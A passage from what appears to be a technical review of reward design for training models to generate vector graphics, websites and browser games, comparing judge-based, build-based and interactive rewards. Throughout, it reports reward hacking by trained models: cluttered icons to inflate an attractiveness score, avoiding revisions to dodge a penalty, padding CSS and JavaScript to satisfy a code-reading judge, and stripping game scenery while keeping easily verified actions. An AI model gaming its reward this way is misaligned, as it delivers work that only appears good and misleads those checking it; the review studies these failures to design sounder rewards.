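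On one set of illustrations, adding the intermediate scores reduced the pixel error to 1.17, from 5.08 with training on the final picture alone. The files were also less than half as long, and the drawings were better on all six quality measures than with any weight on the length term. People who compared the drawings with the target preferred those made with intermediate scores to those from the model trained on final pictures 74% of the time.

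### Signals that agree less with people

Ran and colleagues provide the clearest case of a composite reward that failed. They trained copies of the same model to draw from a description, each with a different reward. One reward combined CLIP with a network that rates how attractive an image is and another that predicts which images people prefer. The table gives results for icons. Its last two rows show training with a judge, using either one rubric for all prompts or a separate rubric for each prompt.

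| Reward | Attractiveness score | Quality score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 0.395 | 300 |
| CLIP, attractiveness and preference | 6.21 | 0.262 | 6,300 |
| Judge, one rubric for all prompts | 4.79 | 0.591 | 300 |
| Judge, a rubric for each prompt | 4.87 | 0.683 | 700 |

With the three-network reward, the model covered its icons in dense overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. This raised the attractiveness network's score but made the icons worse than before training. On illustrations, the quality score rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.464, while the CLIP score fell. Using three signals did not prevent reward gaming, because a large gain on one could offset losses on the others.

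The quality score comes from another judge with a general rubric, so it favours the models trained with judges. But in a blind comparison of 150 pairs, people preferred the drawings of the model trained with individual rubrics 122 times and those of the untrained model 14 times, with 14 ties. The comparison did not include the model trained on the three-network reward.

Whether a signal works also depends on the kind of drawing. An arrow pointing to the wrong box changes a diagram's meaning but very few of its pixels. *VFIG* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a judge that checks whether the required elements are present, aligned and connected, and whether details such as text are right. For charts, *Chart2SVG* (2026) warns that perceptual scores can miss small geometric errors that change the data. *Visual-ERM* (2026) found that training a strong model on DINO similarity made its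 SVG output worse, while a reward model trained to compare images improved it.

*GVR-Coder* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts points for visual defects in diagrams. A model could raise that score by drawing fewer shapes, since there would be fewer chances for defects, so the reward also compares the number of elements with the number in a reference file.

The judge used by He and colleagues agreed well with people on 100 examples, with a correlation of 0.89, but this does not show how well it held up as a training reward. In their final tests, the trained model led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.5 points when scored by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used in training, but by only 0.1 when scored by GPT-5.2. The difference between these leads is too small to establish that the model had learned Gemini's preferences, though it is what one would expect if it had.

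## Websites that build and render: WebGen-R1 and related systems

A request for a website seldom comes with a picture of the finished site, so training usually cannot rely on a target image as it can for vector graphics. A program can, however, always check whether the site builds. For most modern sites, a build tool gathers the source files, finds the libraries they use and translates everything into files a browser can load. It stops at a syntax error or a missing file. It does not run the site, so it cannot detect a fault like this one:

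```jsx
<button onClick={() => {}}>Place order</button>
```

`onClick` holds the function that runs when a customer clicks, and here that function is empty. The page builds, the button appears in the browser and clicking it causes no error, but the bakery never gets an order.

The WebGen-Bench benchmark tests for such faults. It contains 101 descriptions of websites, from a clinic's information pages to a poker game with chat, and 647 checks of what the sites should do. An interactive judge, a model that clicks and types in the running page, carries out each check and answers yes, partly or no. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one failed check, in which the judge clicked the "About Us" link on a recruitment site twice and the page did not change.

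Even when a site starts, it often fails most of these checks. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports results for WebGen-LM-7B, a model fine-tuned to write websites. All of its sites started, but 68% of the checks on them failed. For sites by the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B, 3.7% of checks failed because the site did not start, and another 80.7% failed although the site started.

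### How WebGen-R1 scores a website

The WebGen-R1 project trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write a complete multi-page site in one answer. The model works from a fixed template for React, a widely used library for web interfaces. The template supplies a configuration known to build, so the model only has to write the pages and their components.

A program first checks the answer without running it. The answer must have the required structure, files and commands, and follow some rules about content, such as having valid fields in the file that lists the site's libraries. If it passes, the program installs the libraries, builds the site and starts it on a local server. A browser then takes screenshots of the pages and records any error messages. Finally, GPT-4o grades the site from 0 to 5 using the prompt and the screenshots. The grading criteria are whether colours and components appear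 as specified, the content is relevant, the layout is balanced and the design looks modern.

The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the static checks or the build fail} \\ s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{func}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{cot}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s_vis is GPT-4o's grade, s_func is 1 if the site logs no errors and 0 otherwise, and s_cot is 1 if the model puts its reasoning inside the required tags. The paper calls s_func a "functional integrity" score, but it records only the absence of errors, so the empty order button would get full credit. The team considered using an interactive judge in training but rejected it as too slow, expensive and unreliable.

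If both answers have their reasoning in the right tags, a page graded 4.0 that logs a console error earns 4.1, while an error-free page graded 3.0 earns 3.2. Avoiding errors adds a tenth as much to the reward as one more grade point.

Whether an attempt builds matters a great deal early in training and much less later. The table illustrates this with an invented group of four attempts (the real groups had 16). The fourth attempt fails to build in the first version and is another plain page without errors in the second.

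| Attempt | Reward | Advantage if the fourth fails | Advantage if all build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4, no errors | 4.2 | +0.78 | +1.10 |
| Grade 4, console error | 4.1 | +0.72 | +0.89 |
| Grade 3, no errors | 3.2 | +0.19 | −1.00 |
| Fourth attempt | 0 or 3.2 | −1.69 | −1.00 |

When one of the four attempts fails to build, training slightly encourages the plain page because it builds. Once all four build, training discourages the plain page, and nearly all of the difference between rewards comes from the screenshots.

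The 0.1 bonus for error-free pages can still matter when grades tie. GPT-4o's instructions describe only six grades, so ties are probably common. If all four pages in a group got a 4 and two of them logged errors, the error-free pages would get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, however small.

### What the training changed

The team first trained the model to imitate 600 sites written by GPT-4.1, then trained it for 400 steps with GRPO. They also tested each stage alone. The appearance scores in the table's two middle rows are calculated from percentage gains that the paper reports.

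| Training | Valid renders | Functional success | Appearance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.56% | 1.59% | 2.73 |
| Imitation only | 30.69% | 20.08% | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 26.82% | 18.23% | 3.06 |
| Both | 95.89% | 29.21% | 3.94 |

Only imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised the share of valid renders. Reinforcement learning alone did not, which is odd because a failed build earned zero in that run too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that imitation taught the model roughly how a project fits together, and that reinforcement learning could then improve on this. That may be right, but imitation alone did not raise the share either.

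Compared with imitation alone, the full method tripled the share of valid renders, from 30.56% to 95.89%, while functional success rose by less than half. Functional success should have risen much more if the additional sites had worked as well as the earlier ones, so many of them may only have looked finished. But the two rates may not be directly comparable, because a site with an execution error doesn't count as a valid render but can still pass some checks. The counts are also unclear, because neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of sites out of 101.

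Other models in the same comparison also show how loosely rendering and function are related. GPT-4o produced valid renders for 85.71% of sites and had a functional success rate of 21.60%. DeepSeek-R1 managed only 42.86% valid renders but reached 30.25% functional success. WebGen-R1's overall rate is close to DeepSeek-R1's, which is impressive for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. But the two models passed different kinds of check:

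| Type of check | Before training | WebGen-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function works | 0% | 15.90% | 24.69% |
| The site displays the right data | 3.57% | 30.43% | 37.25% |
| The design follows the instructions | 0% | 54.92% | 33.33% |

"Functional success" therefore includes many design checks. One asks whether a site has a honeydew background and dark olive green components, which a judge can answer from a screenshot. WebGen-R1 improved most on these design checks, and its reward measures them almost directly, since GPT-4o had the requested colours in the prompt and the actual ones in the screenshots. It improved least on whether functions work, which no part of the reward tested. Crowding out would produce this pattern, although the score for working functions did rise from zero. Some of that rise must come from imitating GPT-4.1, because imitation alone had raised the overall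 rate to 20%.

Functional success rose with group size, from 22.39% with two attempts per prompt to 34.79% with 32, which is higher than the main result. The team attributes this to larger groups exploring more. The gate probably contributes too. If 31% of attempts build, both attempts in a group of two fail to build 48% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them, whereas all the attempts in a group of 16 almost never fail together.

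### Whether the appearance score deserves the credit

WebGen-R1's experiments do not test whether it succeeded because it rewarded more than a build. The team trained models with 16 combinations of weights, setting the error term and the reasoning term each to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Every combination kept the full appearance score, so none rewarded a build alone. Even with both weights at 1, appearance supplied up to five of the seven available points.

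In the grid, increasing the reward for error-free pages did not help. The best results came from weights of 0.1 for both terms. Higher weights on the error term generally went with lower appearance scores and fewer valid renders, and often with lower functional success. The decrease in valid renders is surprising, since a valid render is by definition free of execution errors, and a larger reward for avoiding errors should have produced more valid renders. The team warns that too much weight on a sparse yes-or-no signal can hurt visual quality. Noise may also contribute, as the paper does not show how much results vary between runs with the same weights.

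Measuring what the appearance score adds would require training another copy from the same imitation stage, with a reward of 1 for any site that renders. That run would cost less because it would not need GPT-4o. About 31% of sites render at that stage, so the run would start with plenty of successes and failures to learn from. By the time 96% of attempts render, about half of the groups of 16 would contain no failures and so produce no update. The copy might reach the same share of valid renders but produce much plainer pages. It might also match WebGen-R1 on working functions, which would mean that the appearance score had improved only appearance.

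None of the website projects in this section reports such a run. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) uses rewards centred on whether a project runs, but in its main experiment those rewards train a component that chooses the next action, while the language model that writes the code stays fixed.

Another weakness of the appearance results is that GPT-4o graded the sites in both training and evaluation. It gave WebGen-R1's sites a higher score (3.94) than GPT-5's (3.34) and a slightly higher one than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (3.90). WebGen-R1 also outscored GPT-5 on 119 prompts from another collection, with the same judge. A small model with a lot of practice at web design might really make better-looking sites, but it might also have learned to produce designs that GPT-4o grades highly, a possibility that also arose with He and colleagues'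 diagram model. GPT-4o was also the interactive judge of functional success, but taste matters less in judging whether a link works.

The team compared the reward with the opinions of three experienced front-end developers, who rated 101 sites for functionality and visual appeal. Their combined ratings correlated with the reward at r = 0.762, so a straight-line fit to the reward accounts for about 58% of the variation in the ratings (0.762²). That is good agreement for something as subjective as design.

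How relevant GPT-4o's agreement with the developers is to training depends on which sites the developers saw. If some were broken and others polished, any sensible score would agree with the developers fairly well. Late in training, nearly every attempt renders, and GPT-4o has to choose between decent pages, which is harder. The study also did not test whether developers preferred the trained model's sites to those from the imitation stage, so the only evidence that reinforcement learning improved appearance comes from GPT-4o.

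### ReLook and the penalty that discouraged revision

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to improve their own web pages. The model writes a page, a judge model suggests changes based on screenshots, and the model tries again. The same judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, supplies the reward. It receives three screenshots, taken when the page has loaded and one and two seconds later, so they can capture some animation. If any of the three is invalid, the reward is zero. During training, the share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80%.

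Revisions often made a page worse, so the ReLook team first added a penalty for any revision that scored lower than the version before it. The team wanted better revisions, but the model revised less often, which was an easier way to avoid the penalty. For example, suppose the first version scores 0.5, and a revision is equally likely to score 0.6 or 0.4. ReLook averages the scores of all versions, so an attempt with one revision gets 0.55 or 0.45. The average is 0.5, the same as stopping after the first version, so any penalty for the lower score makes stopping the better choice.

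The replacement discards bad revisions instead of penalizing them. The system accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise, the model can try again, up to ten times. A failed revision no longer lowers the reward, so the model has no reason to avoid revising. The number of revision rounds rose during training and settled at about two.

The team added the parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no role in training, scored the pages out of 100 on a sample of 300 tasks:

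| Training | Visual score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Judge's visual score as reward | 24.89 |
| The same, with zero for invalid renders | 25.84 |
| The same, accepting only better revisions | 27.88 |

The gate accounts for about one point of the 6.3-point gain. It probably adds little because a judge that looks at screenshots already tends to score broken pages low. The final figure also includes the benefit of the judge's advice after training. When the finished model revised without seeing its pages or getting advice, it scored 25.44, only 0.55 above the model trained on visual scores without revision.

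Rewarding appearance had mixed effects on function. On a set of web tasks with unit tests, training on visual scores without revision lowered Qwen's pass rate from 65.00% to 63.25% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 57.50% to 61.75%. The full method raised both, to 67.50% and 63.75%. A drop of less than two points in one of two models is weak evidence that rewarding appearance harms function.

ReLook also includes a human comparison, which WebGen-R1 lacks. Five people ran pages from the trained and untrained Qwen models for 100 tasks, without knowing which model had made which page, and decided each task by majority vote. They judged the trained model's page better on 50 tasks, the same on 30 and worse on 20. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce this margin. The result shows that the method as a whole improved the pages people saw. Because the comparison was with the untrained model,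 it doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

### Adding clicks to screenshots

A screenshot can show that a page has an order button, but not whether the button works, so Lu and colleagues added a test of the site's functions to the reward for their WebGen-Agent. The agent builds a site in steps. After a step, a vision-language model can give one score for a screenshot and another for a session in which an interactive judge tries out the site's functions. The reward for a step is the sum of the two scores, and each step gets its own advantage.

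The team first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to imitate about 700 attempts by a stronger model, then trained separate copies on each score alone and on their sum. The table gives the results on WebGen-Bench, where a partly successful check earns half credit.

| Reward | Checks passed | Appearance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Screenshot score | 40.2% | 3.5 |
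| Interactive judge's score | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Both | 45.4% | 3.7 |

This is the most direct evidence from website generation that a second reward signal helps. Summing the two signals beat using either alone on both measures. Oddly, the sum gained 6.5 points on the checks, more than the separate gains of 1.3 and 1.5 points combined. Rewarding only working functions raised the check score no more than rewarding only screenshots did.

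This may be because the two scores have at most six levels each, so many steps tie on one score and the sum separates them. Chance could also explain some of it, because the table gives one figure per reward and doesn't show how much repeated runs differ.

How training used the reward mattered as much as which scores the reward contained. With the same two scores, the result fell to 42.5% when every step in an attempt received the same advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. A version that credited each step with the scores of later steps reached only 38.7%, slightly below the starting point, so testing that version alone might have suggested that the scores were useless.

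The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B supplied the training rewards and also ran the functional checks in the final evaluation. GPT-4o graded appearance, so the appearance gain does not depend on Qwen's scoring. People reviewed samples of Qwen's scores and agreed with 93–96% of those for screenshots and 89–93% of those for interactive sessions. They saw each score before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The scores they reviewed were also for the output of larger models that had not been trained on Qwen's rewards.

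WebGen-Agent comes closest to testing a build signal alone, though without training the model. It gave DeepSeek-V3 different kinds of feedback while the model worked on a site. With only the messages from installing and starting the site, the model passed 45.9% of checks and scored 3.0 for appearance. Adding comments on screenshots raised appearance to 3.6 but the pass rate only to 46.6%. Adding the interactive judge's comments raised the pass rate to 49.9%, while appearance fell to 3.4, perhaps because fixing functions sometimes damaged the layout. Each kind of feedback mainly improved what it measured. Returning to an earlier version after repeated errors, and submitting the best version instead of the last, then improved both scores.

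In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined three signals to train their AesCoder models. A program checks the page's basic syntax and returns 1 or −1 (weight 0.1). GPT-5 grades a screenshot out of 100 (weight 0.8). An interactive judge based on GPT-4o tries up to three actions on the page and gives a point for each that works (weight 0.1). If each signal is scaled from 0 to 1 before weighting, one successful action adds as much to the reward as about four points of GPT-5's grade. If the team used the raw scores, it adds as much as an eighth of a point. Appearance dominates the reward in both cases, as it does in WebGen-R1.

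A page that fails the syntax check can still earn a good score. This suits ordinary web pages better than it would suit React projects, because browsers display pages with many kinds of error. The check's requirements include a text description for every image, which helps blind users but doesn't affect whether the page runs.

The AesCoder comparison has the same gap as WebGen-R1's. Its alternative reward came from a judge model that read the page's code as text. With this text judge, the 4-billion-parameter model's appearance score rose from 78.1 to 79.0, and its average number of working interactions rose from 0.62 to 0.71. With the full reward, they rose to 81.9 and 1.04. The 7-billion-parameter model's appearance score did not improve with the text judge but rose almost three points with the full reward.

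Judging the displayed page instead of its code clearly helped. But the full reward added screenshots, a syntax check and an interactive judge together, and the text judge used different scoring instructions, so the effect of the interactive judge's clicks can't be separated from the other changes. The judges that supplied the reward also scored the benchmark. In a human comparison on 100 prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model won more than 55% of the time against two larger open models and about half the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. That comparison did not include the model before reinforcement learning.

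### Measuring the displayed page without a judge

When a target page exists, a program can compare the generated page with it without a judge model. In *WebRenderBench*, Lai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce a web page from a screenshot. After a browser displays both pages, a program matches their elements and computes separate scores for position, for how many elements line up in rows and columns, and for styles such as colour and font size.

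The team trained copies on each of the three scores alone, on their weighted sum, and on the similarity between the two pages' source code. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the simplest pages, as percentages.

| Reward | Position | Alignment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 40.10 | 37.09 |
| Code similarity | 20.92 | 48.12 | 44.38 |
| Position only | 28.76 | 56.19 | 45.12 |
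| Alignment only | 26.13 | 54.02 | 45.45 |
| Style only | 23.25 | 50.60 | 45.10 |
| All three | 33.55 | 60.28 | 52.22 |

The combined reward improved each quality more than rewarding that quality alone did. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, these qualities look like complements. A model has to include an element before it can place or colour it correctly, so improving one score tends to improve the others. On more complicated pages, the combined reward usually still did better, but its advantage on position nearly disappeared.

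Code similarity was a poor proxy for visual similarity. Rewarding it did not more than double the position score or any other score. In tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, it produced the highest code similarity, but the pages looked no closer to their targets than those produced with the combined reward. Two programmers can write the same page in very different ways, so a model gains little from copying one of them. The tests used the same formulas as the rewards, and no people compared the pages.

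### Giving function a larger share

Two projects from late 2026 focus more on whether a site works. *WebCoder* (2026) trains an agent whose reward comes from a verifier that builds, runs and inspects the finished application. The reward does not depend on the agent's account of its work, so claiming success cannot raise it.

*WebVibe* (2026) uses the reward

$$R = g\,(0.5\,F + 0.5\,V)$$

The gate g is 1 if the page is complete, loads without runtime errors and displays content, and 0 otherwise. F is the share of navigation and widget checks that the page passes in a browser. V is a judge model's score for how closely the page resembles a reference, and counts as zero for any part of the site that the checks cannot reach.

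*WebVibe* gives equal weight to the visual score V and the share of checks passed, which can reverse WebGen-R1's ranking of two pages. An attractive page with V = 0.8 that passes half its checks scores 0.65, while a plainer page with V = 0.6 that passes all of them scores 0.80. If both pages were free of logged errors and had the equivalent grades of 4 and 3, WebGen-R1 would give them 4.2 and 3.2, because it does not penalize dead buttons. *WebVibe*'s newer formula also penalizes a broken menu twice, since the pages behind it fail their checks and lose their visual score. It requires more preparation, because every training prompt needs its own checks and reference pages.

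## Frontend judges and browser games: when the added signal is exploited

Mechanical checks can fail on web apps much as the compile check failed on mathematical statements. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a model trained to write web apps with only a compiler and a linter as its reward. About 74% of its apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. One, meant to plan crop rotation, began with a heading and part of a form, then descended into meaningless repeated words. This behaviour disappeared when the reward also included a judge model that read the code and assessed whether it did the task. But a model can also learn to exploit a judge that reads code.

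### A judge that ranks well and compares badly

The Qwen team's first judge for web pages, described in *The Verification Horizon*, works from a checklist. The team tried it on 671 tasks, averaging 25.9 checklist items each. About 38% of the items concern functions, and the rest cover content, visual design, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge model receives the user's request, the page's source code and several screenshots, and scores each item from 0 to 10. The team calls it static because it does not operate the page.

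The judge ranked eight models much as people did. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.810 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and 0.905 with Qwen3.6-Max. The difference between the two is small, since the team's other rank correlation implies that Qwen3.7-Plus put 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the human order and Qwen3.6-Max put 25.

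The judges did far worse at comparing two models' pages for the same task. Over 15,698 comparisons, they agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judge that ranked the models better had the lower agreement. Random guessing would reach about 50% if every comparison had a winner, so ties presumably count as a third outcome, though the team does not explain how it treated them.

Averaging can turn poor verdicts into a good ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that people prefer model A's page on 50% of tasks and model B's on 15%, and call the other 35% ties. The judge never declares a tie, and it picks the page people prefer only 60% of the time when they have a preference. It therefore agrees with people on 39% of all tasks (0.6 × 65%). If it chooses at random when people see a tie, it prefers A's page on 53.5% of tasks. Over 560 comparisons, the average per pair of models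 in the Qwen data, it would rank A first about 95% of the time.

This works only if the judge's errors do not favour one of the models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. All five agreed poorly with the individual votes. Two still ranked the nine chatbots almost as people did (Kendall correlation 0.89), but another's correlation was only 0.17. Han and Kim also found that a ranking of nine systems is too short to show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic, which is what one most needs to know for training. In the LeetCode experiment, the model could exploit a real monitor's repeated errors but not random ones.

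GRPO also needs a more accurate judge than a ranking does, because attempts by one model are usually closer in quality than pages from different models, and every score counts. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models on 654 pairs of web pages that experts had compared, with ties allowed. When the judges scored each page separately, as they would to produce a reward, they agreed with the experts on 45% to 64% of pairs. Showing them both pages at once raised the best result to 70%. Human judges reached about 85%.

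### Writing more code for a judge that reads it

When the Qwen team used static judges as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model learned to write longer and longer CSS (the code that sets a page's appearance) and JavaScript (the code that makes it respond). This raised the judges' scores, and the team calls this reward hacking.

The judge's instructions help explain why length pays. They state that "dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code", so for an item such as "the form confirms the order", the judge has to look for code that appears to do that. The bakery's page might contain this:

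```css
.confirmation         { display: none; }
.confirmation.visible { display: block; }
```

```js
orderForm.addEventListener("submit", (event) => {
  event.preventDefault();
  confirmation.classList.add("show");
});
```

The script gives the confirmation message the label `show`, but the stylesheet reveals only messages labeled `visible`, so a customer who places an order sees nothing happen. The browser reports no error and the first screenshot looks normal, so a judge has to notice one mismatched word, perhaps among hundreds of lines. Code with more handlers, animations and messages also seems to satisfy more checklist items.

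Telling the judge to be strict did not obviously help. The team wrote a second prompt that told it to verify results rather than just check that code was present. Scores fell and spread out more, but the ranking of the eight models stayed the same. A uniform drop in scores would not affect training under GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the others in its group.

A stronger judge model might not solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions with checklists as the reward. They measured the share of newly credited checklist items that three stronger judges all rejected. During training on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B.

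Even then, judges without a checklist preferred the answers the model had given before training. The gains were mostly on items that check whether something is present, and these items were associated with longer answers, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. The judge was mostly right about the items, but the checklist did not account for the harm done by adding more content. Extra features can raise a web page's score in the same way unless an item penalises clutter.

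### A judge that clicks

The Qwen team's remedy was to give the judge a recording of the page in use. Its interactive judge works in four steps:

1. The system extracts the page's text and controls, notes which keys the page responds to, and writes two checklists, one of critical requirements and one of details.
2. A planner model writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
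3. A browser carries out the list while the system records the screen, changes to the page and error messages.
4. A judge model scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklists.

Most agents choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The Qwen team decided against this because it takes more resources and because one wrong step can spoil the steps that follow. *WebDevJudge* supports the second concern. A judge that operated the pages step by step agreed with experts on at most 61% of pairs, slightly less than the best model that scored pages without interacting with them. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate between planning and execution.

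However, a plan written in advance can miss things. When the Qwen team showed the planner the checklist before it chose its actions, both tested models scored about 15 points higher on the team's rating scale, probably because the ordinary plans had failed to reach some working features.

The training curves show that reinforcement learning with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than with either of two static judges, which the team calls visual and hybrid, while the length of the model's output stayed stable. The team attributes these results to the reward coming from the page's behaviour and not from its source code. That is only partly true, since the judge still receives the source code, but a recording of a button that does nothing makes it harder for the judge to assume the code works. The curves contain no human ratings, and if the interactive judge also supplied the test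 scores, the comparison favours that judge.

The human evidence comes from a different use of the judge. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four pages for each task, and the team fine-tuned the model on the pages the interactive judge kept. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. On QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark with chess-style ratings, its score rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to beating the earlier version about 55% of the time. The human result is stronger evidence because the interactive judge also scores QwenWebBench.

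Filtering puts much less pressure on a judge than reinforcement learning does, because it only selects among pages the model already writes, while reinforcement learning can push the model toward the judge's errors over many updates. The improvement from 78 to 84 shows that the judge selects good training examples, but not that it resists exploitation. *The Verification Horizon* gives no result for fine-tuning on pages chosen at random or by a static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge's clicking.

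The team measured the interactive judge's noise by scoring the same recordings again over 300 tasks. A model's rating varied with a standard deviation of 8.5 to 11.4 points. The two models in the test differed by about 40 points, so the judge can reliably distinguish them. But GRPO uses the scores of single pages, and if the errors are independent, each of those scores is about 17 times as noisy as an average over 300 pages.

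### Playing the game before scoring it

A fixed list of actions is a poor test of a game in which the player has to react. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built WebCatalyst, a training system whose judge plays each game step by step. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 640 requests for browser games, adapted from Reddit posts, with five attempts per request.

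An agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra plays each game for up to eight turns. At each turn it looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking, moving the mouse or holding down two keys. The game's clock stops while the agent decides, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. A judge then compares the screenshots from before and after the action. It also receives a record of where the click landed, which helps it distinguish a broken button from a missed click.

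At the end, another judge call turns the notes on every turn into a score from 0 to 100. Reliable interaction and fit with the request each count for 20%, the attractiveness of the screenshots counts for 15%, and four other qualities share the rest. Serious faults cap the score, so a game whose Start button does not work, for instance, can get at most 35.

When this interaction score was the only reward, training made the model's games work better but look worse. On the games in *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent tries out each page before a judge scores it, the function score rose from 56.1 to 60.5 out of 100, but the appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3, which lowered the average of the two. Wang and colleagues found that the model could raise its reward by simplifying the scenery or leaving out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify.

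The weights make this easy to understand. A 20-point drop in attractiveness lowers the total by 3 points, and a 15-point gain in reliable interaction makes up for it. The final judge also receives written notes but no screenshots. Wang and colleagues call the result reward hacking. It looks to me at least as much like crowding out, since a separate benchmark confirmed that the games worked better. But the reward was also meant to cover appearance, and to the extent that the judge failed to detect the decline, the model was exploiting an error too.

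### A penalty for looking worse

WebCatalyst's remedy, the Visual Anchor, compares each game with a reference. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a game for every request, and the agent plays it. The system picks the highest-scoring screenshot from the reference game and from the new one, and a judge rates how much worse the new one looks, from 0 to 100. If R is the interaction score and D is this rating, the reward is

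$$r = \frac{R - D}{100}$$

A game that looks at least as good as the reference has a D of 0 and gets no bonus. For example, without the penalty, a plain game with an interaction score of 80 gets a reward of 0.80 and beats a more attractive game with a score of 70. If the judge gives the plain game a D of 30, its reward falls to 0.50, below the other game's 0.70.

The third component, Action-Trace Credit, changes which parts of the code get the credit. WebCatalyst records which JavaScript functions run during each successful action and finds the tokens that make them up. It multiplies the advantage of those tokens by

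$$w = 1 + 0.5\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,0.9^{d}$$

Here A is the page's advantage, and sgn(A) is its sign, +1 or −1. The depth d is 0 for the function that does the work, 1 for the function that called it, and so on. All other tokens have a weight of 1, and a final rescaling keeps the page's average advantage the same.

Suppose pressing the space bar runs a key handler, which calls a function named `jump`. If the game as a whole is better than its group's average, the tokens of `jump` get a weight of 1.5 and those of the handler get 1.45. If the game is worse than average, the weights are 0.5 and 0.55, which reduces the penalty on the code for the jump that worked.

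The team added the components one at a time. The last column gives the share of checks passed on WebGen-Bench, the website benchmark from the previous section.

| Training | Games: appearance | Games: function | Games: average | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 | 48.8% |
| Interaction score | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 52.2% |
| With penalty, compared with the model's own earlier games | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 55.5% |
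| With penalty, compared with GPT-5.5's games | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 | 56.8% |
| With GPT-5.5 penalty and credit for code that ran | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 56.9% |

The penalty restored the games' appearance, but the version with GPT-5.5's references lost about half of the improvement in function. The original problem would not have shown up in the website scores, which rose when the interaction score was used alone, even as the games got uglier.

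Using the model's own earlier games as the reference is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding omitted attributes at their current levels. Appearance did stay roughly level, scoring 81.5 before training and 82.7 at the end. But several scores declined later in training with this reference, while they stayed fairly stable with GPT-5.5's games as the reference.

The experiment does not show whether the reference games were necessary. The penalty also made appearance count for much more, since each point of D takes away a full point of the interaction score, while a point of attractiveness adds only 0.15. Raising the weight of attractiveness might have had a similar effect without any references, but Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

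Action-Trace Credit produced the largest single gain, adding 5.0 points to the average on games. Oddly, it improved appearance as much as function, although it gives extra credit only to JavaScript that runs. Faster learning may be one reason. The model reached 56–57% on the website benchmark by about step 30 of training with the credit, compared with about step 70 without it. But faster learning may not fully explain the result, because the table's 56.8% for the version without the credit matches the training curve at around step 70, which suggests that this version had trained for longer.

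The average score on games rose from 68.8 to 75.3, and the share of website checks passed rose from 48.8% to 56.9%, even though most of the training requests were for games. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.1 on games and 57.0% on websites, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and 59.3%. On websites, the pass rate rose by 8.3 points for functional checks and 7.4 points for design checks, a much more even gain than WebGen-R1's. Both benchmarks use different judge models from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned one judge's preferences.

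### How well the judge matched people

Wang and colleagues checked the interaction score against their own ratings. They collected more than 70 pages that models of varying ability had made from ten prompts, then used and rated each page without knowing which model had made it. The scores from WebCatalyst's judge correlated at 0.812 with these ratings. A judge given the source code, screenshots and a checklist reached only 0.309, and one given the source code alone reached 0.065.

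The 0.309 is far below the 0.81 to 0.905 that the Qwen team reported for a judge with the same kinds of evidence. One likely reason is that the Qwen figures compare averages for whole models, while the 0.309 compares single pages. A difference in material may also contribute, since a screenshot shows little about whether a game is playable.

The raters used a simplified version of the judge's criteria, which probably raised their agreement with the judge. They also did not compare games from before and after training, so no human evaluation confirms the gains.

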